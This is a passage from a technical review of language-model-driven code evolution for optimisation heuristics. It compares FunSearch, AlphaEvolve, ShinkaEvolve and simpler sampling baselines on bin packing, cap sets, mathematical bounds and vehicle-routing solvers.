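| Weibull | ab-WorstFit, a = 1, b = 21 | 0.12% fewer than c14, 0.15% fewer than EoH's rule | 3.39% |

They found the thresholds by trying many pairs, which took a few minutes on a laptop. Picking the best pair may explain some of the very small lead over c14 and EoH's rule, but several other pairs did about as well. Even a tie would support their point, because two thresholds could then replace a formula that took up to a million model calls to find.

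With new thresholds for each distribution, the best of the three versions also beat every evolved rule on the other uniform and Weibull distributions tested. That comparison favours the two-threshold rule, since the evolved rules kept constants fitted to their original training data. A fairer test would also rerun FunSearch or EoH for each distribution. Still, anyone adapting the two-threshold rule knows which numbers to change and why.

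### Why the advantage disappears on short lists

Leaving a gap open uses an extra bin if no matching item arrives, which is consistent with the earlier tests on short lists. In the example above, if the list had ended with the item of size 50, best fit would have used one bin and c12 would have used two. On average, best fit beats c12 on lists of fewer than 90 items. The disadvantage of c14 on short lists is even larger.

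This waste hardly grows on longer lists. The Weibull items average about 40 units, so 5,000 of them need roughly 2,000 bins and 100,000 need roughly 40,000. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported that FunSearch's rule exceeded the lower limit by 0.68 per cent on the shorter lists and 0.03 per cent on the longer ones. That is about a dozen extra bins in both cases, presumably because most of them had not yet received a matching item when the list ended. Best fit's excess grew from about 80 bins to about 1,500, because it keeps creating gaps that nothing will fill.

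Asta, Özcan and Parkes described this "horizon effect" in *CHAMP* (2016), seven years before FunSearch. They wrote a rule by hand for bins of 9 units that never closes a bin unless it is perfectly full. On lists of ten million items, its bins approached 100 per cent fullness. The best policy for a short list can be completely different, and on lists of 50 items, first fit and best fit beat the best rule they had evolved.

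The two-threshold rule also does badly when all the items are much smaller than b, because it stops filling each bin when about b units remain. Herrmann and Pallez calculate that it can then need c/(c − b) times the minimum number of bins, where c is the capacity. With their thresholds, that is 19 per cent more than the minimum for bins of 150 units and 27 per cent more for bins of 100. The rule is therefore useful only where small items are rare. About 8 per cent of the Weibull items and none of the uniform items are smaller than 20 units.

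### Tuning or discovery

Beating best fit would be more impressive if specialists had tried and failed to beat it on the same kind of data, but Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on online packing with these distributions. Theorists had mostly studied uniform sizes that start at zero. If those sizes go up to at most half a bin, first fit and best fit are already close to perfect on long lists, because there is always a small item to fill a gap. A minimum item size creates the dead gaps that c12 avoids. Herrmann and Pallez suspect that nobody had published a rule for this case because nobody thought it important.

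They missed some relevant work. Asta and colleagues had studied the same uniform distribution, with capacity 150 and sizes from 20 to 100. Their "policy matrix" is a table with a score for every combination of item size and free space, and each item goes into the bin with the highest score. A genetic algorithm, with no language model, filled in the table. On lists of 100,000 items, the resulting rule filled bins to 97.88 per cent on average, compared with 95.82 per cent for best fit. That amounts to 2.1 per cent fewer bins, about the same saving as c12 made on lists of 500. (The difference in length makes it impossible to say which is better.)

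The principle appeared even earlier in *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics* (Özcan and Parkes, 2011), which examined an evolved table for bins of 20 units and items of 5 to 10. An item of size 5 could go into a bin with exactly 5 units free, but never into one with 6 to 10. Özcan and Parkes explained that a rule should avoid choices that leave unusable space. Asta and colleagues added that the rule must sometimes accept a small loss, because forbidding all such choices made the packing much worse. These observations correspond to the thresholds b and a.

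So Herrmann and Pallez were wrong that nobody had studied such instances, at least the uniform ones, but this history strengthens their main conclusion. c12 is a rediscovery by the novelty test. Romera-Paredes and colleagues discussed earlier packing rules from genetic programming, but not the policy matrices. The history also weakens the suggestion that the problem had seemed too minor to publish on.

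However, the earlier researchers had not found the simple version. Özcan and Parkes thought a neat arithmetic formula was unlikely to capture their irregular tables, and Asta and colleagues found that penalizing irregularity reduced performance. A table for capacity 150 has thousands of entries. Reducing it to two thresholds is a real contribution to understanding the problem, and people made that reduction after studying the output of a language-model search.

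This supports a reply to Herrmann and Pallez that they partly accept. They admit that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them find theirs. Finding out that a better rule exists can be a large part of the work, since researchers rarely know in advance whether an improvement is possible. Herrmann and Pallez answer that this knowledge made their search better informed but did not give the machine any insight. But c12's code also contained the shape of their rule and approximate values for both thresholds, 7 and 21. Their case is stronger for c14, where the principle emerged only from experiments.

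Romera-Paredes and colleagues also recommend that researchers examine evolved programs. FunSearch produces a solution, researchers look for interesting features in it, and those features guide a further search. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that their own study fits this description. The episode is therefore evidence that evolved code can help specialists, but not that the search understood the problem or discovered the principle on its own.

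Herrmann and Pallez also object to the word "discovery" because of how other researchers used the result. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper, and 91 of these mentioned bin packing. Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the evolved packing rules. In follow-up papers, researchers designed new search systems or tested the old rules.

### A discovery on an established problem

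FunSearch's best-known mathematical result, on cap sets, passes several of the tests that its packing rules fail. A cap set is a collection of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines wrap around from 2 to 0, so three different points are on a line exactly when their sum in every coordinate is a multiple of 3. With two coordinates, the largest cap set has four points, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians know the maximum size only for up to six coordinates.

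The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, according to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). FunSearch found one with 512. The program's fixed skeleton repeatedly added the allowed point with the highest priority, and the search evolved the priority function from one that treated all points equally. The choice of baseline or test data can't make this result look better than it is, because specialists had been trying to build large cap sets for decades and a computer can check all 22 million triples of points in the new set.

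They had also worked on the growth rate C, where the largest cap sets have roughly Cⁿ points for large n. Tyrrell (2022), in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, lists only two earlier improvements to the lower bound since 1970, to 2.2101 and then to 2.2174 in 2004, and raises it to 2.2180. FunSearch raised it to 2.2202 in two stages, and people read the code between the stages.

In the first stage, FunSearch looked for an "admissible set", a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. The best program raised the bound to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that this program treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and found that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set it produced unchanged. They then searched only sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search small enough to handle 24 coordinates and raised the bound to 2.2202. A researcher's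 account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the symmetry as a new insight into the problem. About four fifths of the total improvement came after people had noticed the symmetry.

Here, researchers learned something from reading the code that the score alone could not have shown them, and the gain was easy to measure. Other mathematical work has since used the result. *X-evolve* (2025), another language-model search, extended the method to 27 coordinates and obtained a bound of 2.2203. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, November 2026) proved a bound of 2.2292, an advance about four times as large as FunSearch's. One building block of Lu's construction comes from projecting FunSearch's 512-point set from eight dimensions to seven.

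The cap-set result is therefore much better evidence of novelty than c12 or c14, but it is weaker evidence about heuristics, as is a record on a benchmark instance. People also contributed heavily to the higher bound by supplying the theory of admissible sets, recognising the symmetry and reformulating the search.

### Searching for principles before code

If the valuable product of a search is a principle, the search could work on principles directly. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ReEvo this way in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*. The original ReEvo evolves programs and then derives lessons from their scores. The new version keeps a population of written principles. The language model writes a program to test each principle, and the program's score counts as the principle's score. Crossover and mutation then change the principles, and the model writes new programs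 to test them.

For packing, a principle might be "do not leave a gap smaller than the smallest item", which many different programs could implement. Nguyen and colleagues describe the trade-off with upper limits on how far the chosen heuristic's expected loss on new instances exceeds the best possible (losses run from 0 to 1):

- code first: √(I_code / 2n)
- principles first: δ + √(I_principle / 2n)

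Here n is the number of training instances, and I measures how strongly the chosen program or principle depends on which instances are used. The extra term δ is the quality lost by replacing a program with a standard implementation of its principle. With 50 instances, reducing I from 4 to 1 lowers the square root from 0.2 to 0.1, so the principle-first limit is lower if δ is below 0.1. These are only upper limits, so they don't show which method does better in practice. For c12, δ would be small, since Herrmann and Pallez's simplified version packs almost identically.

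Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the final program or principle from a travelling salesman search helps other searches, by adding it to the prompts for two routing problems. In open routing, vehicles do not return to the depot. The table shows the percentage gap to the best result in the comparison for problems with 500 customers. The tree search is MCTS-AHD, which they rebuilt in the same way.

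| Search | Capacitated routing, from scratch | With transfer | Open routing, from scratch | With transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReEvo, code first | 8.8 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 25.5 |
| ReEvo, principles first | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| Tree search, code first | 8.8 | 13.1 | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Tree search, principles first | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

In every column, searching for principles worked better than searching for code. Transferring a principle did less harm than transferring code, but it helped in only one of the four cases shown. On a third routing problem, transfer helped more often. DeepACO, a method guided by a neural network, beat all these searches on both problems at this size.

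In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues left half of the candidates unscored. Progress on the training instances slowed, but the principle-first version of ReEvo did better on public travelling salesman instances. Its gap for 500 to 1,000 cities fell from 0.96 to 0.87 per cent, while the code-first version's gap barely changed, from 1.43 to 1.41 per cent. They suggest that scoring fewer candidates gives the search less opportunity to overfit.

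These experiments evaluate a principle by the programs a language model writes from it. They don't test whether the principle is true, new or useful to a specialist, the questions Herrmann and Pallez asked about the packing rules. *RELIC* (2026) also extracts principles from programs for use elsewhere, in its case for planning by several agents. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the interpretation to people. Its interface explains and compares evolved programs during the search, and lets the user suggest changes, merge programs or ban an approach.

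## What the evolutionary search adds to the language model

Every code-evolution system relies on a language model trained on a great deal of material about algorithms. Sampling many programs from that model and keeping the best one might therefore work almost as well as evolving them. A fair test gives both methods the same model, prompt, scorer and budget. Many papers on new systems leave this test out, but several groups have run versions of it since 2025.

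### Nine mathematical problems at 20 dollars each

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, chose nine problems on which AlphaEvolve had improved the best published bound. For each problem, a program outputs a mathematical object, and the scorer computes the bound it proves. In circle packing, for instance, the program places 26 non-overlapping circles in a square of side 1, and its score is the sum of their radii. A program needs to find only one good object, so, unlike a packing rule, it doesn't have to work on new instances.

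They tried two simple methods with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran successfully, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds it starts again from nothing.

Neither method favours high-scoring programs as examples. For comparison, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's open-source system, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and two cheaper Gemini models.

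Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe a much more elaborate search. Like FunSearch, it keeps separate populations on islands. Within an island, it can pick a parent with a probability proportional to

σ(λ(F − F_median)) × 1/(1 + N)

Here F is the program's score, N is the number of children it already has, λ is a setting, and σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, passing 0.5 when F equals the median. An average program with no children has a weight of 0.5, so ShinkaEvolve is twice as likely to pick it as an excellent program with three children, which has a weight of about 0.25. If new code closely resembles existing code, ShinkaEvolve uses another model to check whether it is different enough to be worth testing. It also sends more calls to the language models that have recently produced the largest improvements.

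Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. AlphaEvolve's results come from its original paper, and its budget is unknown.

| Problem | Better if | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
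| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio of 16 points | lower | 12.890 | 12.8893 | 12.8892 | 12.8892 | 12.8892 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points | higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
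| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling beat it on two, tied on two and lost on five. So sequential sampling was about as good as ShinkaEvolve here, and independent sampling was somewhat worse. Both took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because more of their programs can run in parallel.

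AlphaEvolve improved on all nine earlier records, ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling on four each, and independent sampling on two.

Sampling fell furthest short on the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. (In the plane it is six.) AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, while both sampling methods reached only 438. Gideoni and colleagues had expected an iterative method to help on this problem, because models often list the balls directly instead of extending a known arrangement. But with a $20 budget, sequential sampling did no better than independent sampling, and ShinkaEvolve did worse than either. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so its lead can't be attributed to evolution alone.

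Another weakness of the experiment is that ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, because one run of all three methods cost more than $70. ShinkaEvolve's results also depend on its settings, and with the defaults it could not compete with the sampling methods, so the researchers adjusted it. An earlier version of the study, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), found that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems. The count fell to four in the later version, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact number.

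### Hints and formulations

Independent sampling scored slightly lower than ShinkaEvolve on circle packing because it lacked a function that ShinkaEvolve's starting program includes. The function computes the largest possible radii once the centres are fixed. When Gideoni and colleagues added a similar function to the prompt, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's score of 2.63598 with 1,000 programs.

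Expert knowledge can also hurt a search. The same starting program arranges the circles in rings, and two of the three ShinkaEvolve runs that began from it ended with worse packings. All three runs that began from a crude program, which places tiny circles at fixed positions, reached 2.63598.

Changing the problem formulation made a bigger difference. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. Under certain conditions, A(f) × A(f̂) cannot be smaller than some constant C, so any function with a small product gives an upper bound on C. In 2017 Gonçalves and colleagues looked among functions of the form

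f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) × e^(−πx²)

where the H's are standard polynomials, called Hermite polynomials, evaluated at √(2π)x. These functions equal their own Fourier transforms, which leaves only the four coefficients α to choose. They reached 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, searching the same family, reached 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms instead of four and rescaled the polynomials because the large ones caused numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods then reached 0.3482 for $20 each. They improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve had gained within the old formulation. The choice of search method made no visible difference in either formulation.

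This is one problem out of nine, picked because every method had reached the same value. Adding terms to a series is also a fairly obvious idea for a mathematician. But none of the searches could have tried it, because the scorer accepted only the old family of functions.

Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, changed a different part of the formulation, the code that the model has to write. Normally the model writes a whole program that finds a good arrangement. They asked for three functions instead, to create an arrangement, improve it, and disturb it by a given amount. A fixed loop then applies basin-hopping, a classical optimisation method:

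1. Create several arrangements, improve each and keep the best.
2. Disturb the best arrangement and improve the result.
3. Keep the new arrangement if it is at least as good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ever smaller disturbances, then start again with large ones.

They tested this on packing 11 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The best human packing needed a side of 3.9434, and AlphaEvolve's 3.9301. Ordinary evolution with an open-source system, GigaEvo, reached 3.9296. The three-function version reached 3.9245 with the same evolution settings and time limits. Its code also set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons, whereas GigaEvo's best program produced overlapping hexagons when they ran it on more hexagons. The three-function version's code set records for 17 and 23 hexagons only after an expert edited it, for example by replacing its numerical optimiser.

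Later work with AlphaEvolve had already raised the bound for the second autocorrelation inequality from 0.8962 to 0.96102. The program evolved by Kravatskiy and colleagues reached 0.9512 without help. After a person modified it to start from AlphaEvolve's solution, it reached a new record of 0.96258.

### When the score is noisy

A program that achieves a mathematical bound only has to do so once. Gideoni and colleagues also studied a task with noisy scores, the design of agent scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times and combine the replies into one answer. They tested the scaffolds on the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, using GPT-4.1-nano with up to ten calls per question. ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS and independent sampling each generated dozens of scaffolds and selected the one with the highest accuracy on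 the 2024 questions, with each question asked three times.

On the 2025 questions, the accuracy of all three chosen scaffolds fell by more than 10 per cent. Harder questions may explain part of the drop, but a hand-made scaffold, which asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5 per cent. The rest is probably the winner's curse, since the chosen scaffolds also scored lower when they were rerun on the 2024 questions.

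Lange and colleagues reported that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold clearly beat majority voting. With ten runs per question, Gideoni and colleagues found that majority voting beat ShinkaEvolve's scaffold on the 2025 questions, and that this scaffold had a 49 per cent chance of beating the one from independent sampling. Measuring the scaffolds better helped more than improving the search. When Gideoni and colleagues retested promising scaffolds on more questions before choosing one, independent sampling found a scaffold that matched but did not beat majority voting with ten answers.

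### One agent instead of a population

Unlike the work on bounds and scaffolds, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, ran the comparison on heuristics for three combinatorial problems: the travelling salesman problem, vehicle routing and flow-shop scheduling. They argue that human-designed search procedures hold back strong models, so their method leaves most decisions to the model. It has no population. The model writes one heuristic at a time, receives its score, running time and any error message, and chooses what to try next. After every five attempts, it summarises what it has learned. The summary and the best heuristic so far stay in the prompt, while older records drop out.

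Zhu and colleagues compared SimpleEvol with FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo, using ten language models and 820 candidate heuristics per run, with three runs for each combination. They defined two measures. The first is the "handcraftedness" of a framework:

AHI = M + K + log₁₀(1 + Q)

M is the number of components that select the candidate for the next model call. K is the number of kinds of request to the model, and Q is the average number of calls per run. EoH, for example, has M = 2, K = 4 and Q = 828, which gives 2 + 4 + 2.92 = 8.92.

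The second measure, "intelligence conversion efficiency", is how much a framework benefits from a stronger model. A model's strength is the geometric mean of its scores on four public benchmarks, each divided by the weakest model's score. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the ten models, has a strength of 1, and GPT-5-mini, the strongest, has 2.68. A framework's performance with a model is 1 divided by the average gap. The measure is the slope of the best-fit line for performance against strength.

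In the table below, the columns without GPT-5-mini come from refitting the lines to the published results for the other nine models.

| Framework | Handcraftedness | Travelling salesman slope | Without GPT-5-mini | Vehicle routing slope | Without GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 0.6 | 6.21 | 3.4 |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 0.6 | 5.44 | 3.0 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 0.4 | 3.66 | 2.7 |
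| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 2.08 | −0.6 |

On both problems, the less handcrafted frameworks have steeper slopes. But the travelling salesman slopes depend mostly on GPT-5-mini, and without it SimpleEvol's slope is about the same as FunSearch's. Zhu and colleagues refitted the lines with one model removed at a time, but reported only the mean and spread of the ten resulting slopes. The mean hardly changes because nine of the ten fits still include GPT-5-mini. Measuring performance as 1/gap adds to this model's influence, because reducing a gap from 8 to 6 per cent raises performance by 4.2, while reducing it from 14 to 12 per cent raises it by 1.2.

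SimpleEvol did well with GPT-5-mini and had the best results of the four methods compared. Its constructive rules for the travelling salesman problem produced tours 4.77, 6.47 and 9.49 per cent longer than LKH-3's at 50, 100 and 200 cities. FunSearch came second with 5.50, 7.33 and 10.35 per cent, and ReEvo came last with 7.98, 10.06 and 12.10 per cent. At 100 and 200 cities, even SimpleEvol's rules would probably do worse than 2-opt, which typically has an excess of about 5 per cent.

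The published code suggests that GPT-5-mini, the stronger model, did better because it knew, or worked out, a better way to plan the rest of the tour. GPT-4.1-nano's best rule estimates the value of each possible next city by completing the tour with nearest neighbour. GPT-5-mini's rule plans the whole remaining tour by inserting cities one at a time, partly according to how much would be lost if a city missed its best position, and then returns only the next stop. Insertion is a textbook method that usually beats nearest neighbour.

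The handcraftedness index is open to dispute because counting components takes judgement. Zhu and colleagues count FunSearch's islands and its sampling within islands as two components. They don't count SimpleEvol's rule of always showing the model its best heuristic, because they exclude components that only retain information. Adding one point for it would put SimpleEvol at 7.0, above FunSearch. They found a negative relationship between the index and the slopes under all 216 weightings of the three terms they tried, but reweighting doesn't test how they counted. The relationship is also based on very few frameworks. A fifth, MCTS-AHD, fits the pattern, with the highest index and the lowest slopes.

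In flow-shop scheduling, stronger models produced better rules on instances like those used in the search. On older public instances the trend reversed and all the slopes were negative, probably because the stronger models fitted the training data more closely. GPT-5-mini was the best model tested, so the study can't show whether a minimal framework would keep its lead with the much stronger models of 2026.

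### Selection and refinement

SimpleEvol is a simple method, but it still uses selection. When Zhu and colleagues removed the best heuristic so far from the prompts, the gap on 50 cities rose from 10.0 to 14.6 per cent with GPT-4.1-nano. The gap rose to 13.2 per cent when they removed the summaries, and to 11.7 per cent when they removed the scores, running times and error messages.

Several system designers had reached similar conclusions from ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. Lange and colleagues found that repeatedly rewriting the starting program gave the worst results on circle packing. Always rewriting the best program did well at first but soon stalled, and ShinkaEvolve's weighted choice of which program to rewrite overtook it. *CodeEvolve* (2025) used an open model with 30 billion parameters and compared its full system with repeated prompting and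 with a basic form of evolution. The full system did best, and basic evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it on 26 circles. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) found that performance collapsed when past programs were chosen at random, even though the prompt showed their scores. Hiding the scores mattered far less.

Sequential sampling also shows the model randomly chosen programs with their scores, yet it performed about as well as ShinkaEvolve. One possible reason is that Gemini 2.5 Pro is much more capable than a 30-billion-parameter model and can write a nearly finished program without good examples. The designers also had an incentive to tune their own systems more carefully than the stripped-down versions.

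*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on mathematical and programming-contest problems. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the added lines were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. On the mathematical problems, each run had 100 iterations, but the winning program was typically six edits away from the starting code, and most of the other attempts did not contribute to it.

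The most common kind of edit changed numerical constants. To measure the effect of such edits, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only their constants with a standard tuning method, using 24 evaluations for each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program that the run eventually found. Evolution had produced the structure of the tuned programs, but on these problems a conventional optimiser could have replaced much of the later search.

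They also reran the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76 per cent of the original score. Finding a particular program is therefore partly luck, but the context the search has built up makes reasonably good programs likely.

Some models make better use of that context than others. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 models on eight tasks, including online bin packing, short tours, prompts and equations. They first measured each model's performance without evolution, taking the best of 12 attempts. This score only partly predicted the final result, and models with nearly equal starting scores could finish with very different results. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had the best first generation but not the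 largest gains.

The successful models often refined the programs in the prompt through small improvements, and their later attempts clustered in one region of the search space. Weaker optimisers kept jumping between very different solutions. Novelty by itself did not predict success, and it helped only when the search was already concentrated. Task, starting ability and the typical size of a change together explained 20 per cent of the variation in results, and adding the rate of refinement raised this to 37 per cent.

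Part of this finding is close to circular, since a run that improves more often will usually end with a better result. Zhang and colleagues therefore also had a model with similar starting ability but a lower refinement rate write some of the programs. Results on tours and bin packing got steadily worse as that model's share rose. Swapping models changes more than the refinement rate, though, and most of the 15 models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. The advice to choose a model by its performance inside the loop carries over to newer models.

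### Dividing the credit

The language model, the search and the problem formulation can partly substitute for one another, so giving each a percentage of the credit would mean little. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve scored 2.63598 without the helper function and independent sampling reached the same score with it, so the improvement could be credited to either the search or the helper function.

The model supplies the ideas and most of the code. In SimpleEvol's travelling salesman tests, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini reduced the average gap from 13.9 to 6.9 per cent. With GPT-5-mini, replacing ReEvo with SimpleEvol reduced it from 10.1 to 6.9 per cent. The other eight models had gaps between 11 and 15 per cent with SimpleEvol, with no clear relation to model strength, so a moderately better model does not guarantee better heuristics.

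The search helps by running many programs and building on the good ones. Even independent sampling needs a scorer and hundreds of attempts. The evidence that islands, reflection and specialised prompts help is much weaker, at least for capable models and small budgets. They may still help in long searches, since AlphaEvolve improved all nine records and nobody has tested simple sampling with a comparable budget. Search also still helps newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the hard FrontierOR problems with it, although the same number of independent attempts would probably have produced some of those gains.

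People limit what a search can find by deciding which objects or programs the scorer accepts. This can take them months, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* documents. Machines can already do some of the preparation. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), a system that searched the literature before proposing code raised the score on a molecular prediction task from 0.791 to 0.815. It reached 0.797 when it relied on the model's own knowledge instead.

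Changing a problem's formulation is harder to automate. Gideoni and colleagues did this for the uncertainty inequality, and they know of no code-evolution system that has done the same. Such a system would have to rewrite its own scorer, and someone would then have to check that the new scorer still measures the original problem.

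## Evolved changes to leading routing, satisfiability and integer-programming solvers

Most of the evolved rules described so far competed with simple textbook methods such as best fit. Since 2025 several teams have evolved one or more parts of a leading solver, which is a harder test because there is little room for improvement. The routing solver AILS-II, for example, already comes within 0.1 per cent of the best-known solutions on the usual benchmark, and its designers have probably tried the obvious changes.

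When a language model modifies a leading solver, most of the resulting solver's strength still comes from people. Human researchers often build on existing solvers too. In a 2021–22 contest described in DIMACS's *Highlights from the Challenge & beyond*, four of the five best entries for capacitated vehicle routing were built on hybrid genetic search (HGS).

### Removing customers in AILS-II

AILS-II, an iterated local search designed without a language model, repeatedly damages a good solution and repairs it. In *AILS-II* (Máximo, Cordeau and Nascimento, 2022), it had an average gap of 0.0456 per cent on the 100 routing instances with 100 to 1,000 customers, compared with 0.0881 per cent for HGS. It also beat HGS on all ten instances in a set of much larger problems.

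After building a first solution, the solver repeats four steps:

1. It removes ω customers from their routes and reinserts each one near its closest neighbour or where it adds the least distance.
2. Local search moves customers within and between routes, first to correct overloaded vehicles and then to shorten the routes.
3. The result becomes the new reference solution if its cost is below a threshold, f_min + η × (f_avg − f_min). With a lowest cost of 100,000, an average of 100,400 and η = 0.25, the threshold is 100,100.
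4. The solver adjusts ω to keep the changes at a target size, measured by the number of legs that differ between two solutions. If the target is 30 legs and recent changes averaged 20, ω rises from 10 to 10 × 30/20 = 15.

Each time AILS-II removes customers, it picks one of two rules at random. One removes consecutive customers on a route, and the other removes those closest to a randomly chosen customer.

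*Enhancing CVRP Solver through LLM-driven Automatic Heuristic Design* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolved only this removal rule. Its system, AILS-AHD, uses an EoH-style search with GPT-4o, starting from AILS-II's rule. The three best evolved rules, EN, DDD and PFD, were tested on the 100 instances, with 30 runs per instance and three seconds per customer, or 25 minutes for 500 customers. The last three columns count the instances on which EN was significantly better, significantly worse or not clearly different.

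| Solver or removal rule | Average gap, % | EN better | EN worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGS | 0.109 | 40 | 38 | 22 |
| AILS-II | 0.0702 | 9 | 1 | 90 |
| Route sequences only | 0.0804 | 30 | 6 | 64 |
| Nearest customers only | 0.0687 | 3 | 2 | 95 |
| DDD | 0.0686 | 2 | 3 | 95 |
| PFD | 0.0678 | 7 | 3 | 90 |
| EN | 0.0672 | – | – | – |

EN improves on AILS-II by 0.003 percentage points, or 3 kilometres in a 100,000-kilometre plan. The human-designed improvement from HGS to AILS-II was about 14 times as large in the 2022 tests. Ten of the 100 test instances had also guided the search, which slightly favours the evolved rules.

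The comparison with HGS is less reliable. On most instances, all 30 HGS runs ended with exactly the same total distance, although the method depends heavily on random choices, so the runs probably shared a random seed. If so, each HGS result is effectively a single run, and the significance tests mean little.

### Three new descriptions of an old rule

Xie and colleagues print the code of all three evolved rules, and it is much more conventional than the accompanying descriptions suggest.

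EN picks a random customer and removes every customer within a radius of 2. It then keeps enlarging the radius by 2 and removing the customers inside until it has removed enough. If the last circle contains too many customers, EN removes them in order of index number until it has enough. Coordinates in these instances run from 0 to 1,000, so each enlargement usually adds very few customers. The result is almost the same as removing the nearest customers, which AILS-II already did half the time.

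Xie and colleagues also varied the step size. Steps of 10 and 100 did slightly worse than 2, and steps of 500 or more did much worse. With a step of 500, the first circle covers a large part of the map, and EN removes the lowest-numbered customers in it, however far apart they are. This is further evidence that EN works because it approximates the nearest-customer rule.

DDD is supposed to favour customers with high demand. Its code ranks the customers inside a growing circle by demand and distance, but removes all of them before the circle grows again, so the ranking can only affect which customers are removed from the last ring, which is 1 unit wide.

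PFD keeps both of AILS-II's original versions but chooses the nearest-customer version 80 per cent of the time instead of 50. It also lowers a "frequency" value for each customer it removes, supposedly to vary later choices. Lowering the value has no effect because the code resets the values at every call and never reconsiders a removed customer within a call.

All three rules therefore shift AILS-II towards removing nearby customers, which is closer to retuning one parameter than to a new idea. EN was indistinguishable from the control that always removes the nearest customers on 95 of 100 instances, which supports this reading. A specialist could have tested the same change by editing one number in the original code, the 0.5 threshold above which a random draw selects the sequence version.

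### Eight claimed records

Xie and colleagues tested AILS-AHD on ten instances based on Belgian cities and regions, with 3,000 to 30,000 customers. They report new best-known solutions for eight of them: Antwerp1, Antwerp2, Brussels1, Brussels2, Flanders1, Flanders2, Ghent1 and Leuven2. These runs used EN and lasted ten seconds per customer, or about eight hours for the smallest instance and three and a half days for the largest.

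On 16 November 2026 CVRPLib recorded better solutions for four of the eight instances from Irfan Mahmutogullari, an independent researcher. He used AI-assisted re-optimisation, starting from the previous records and re-solving parts of them with exact methods and HGS. AILS-AHD therefore lacks the official record on at least these four. CVRPLib's entries for that month contain no new values for the other four.

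The sizes of the claimed improvements raise a further problem. The table compares them with the whole change in the official record between the older entries and November 2026:

| Instance | Older official record | Record of 16 November 2026 | Total reduction | Improvement claimed for AILS-AHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels1 | 501,719 (May 2022) | 501,425 | 0.06% | about 0.1% |
| Brussels2 | 345,468 (January 2023) | 344,810 | 0.19% | about 0.25% |
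| Flanders1 | 7,240,118 (January 2023) | 7,238,592 | 0.02% | slight |
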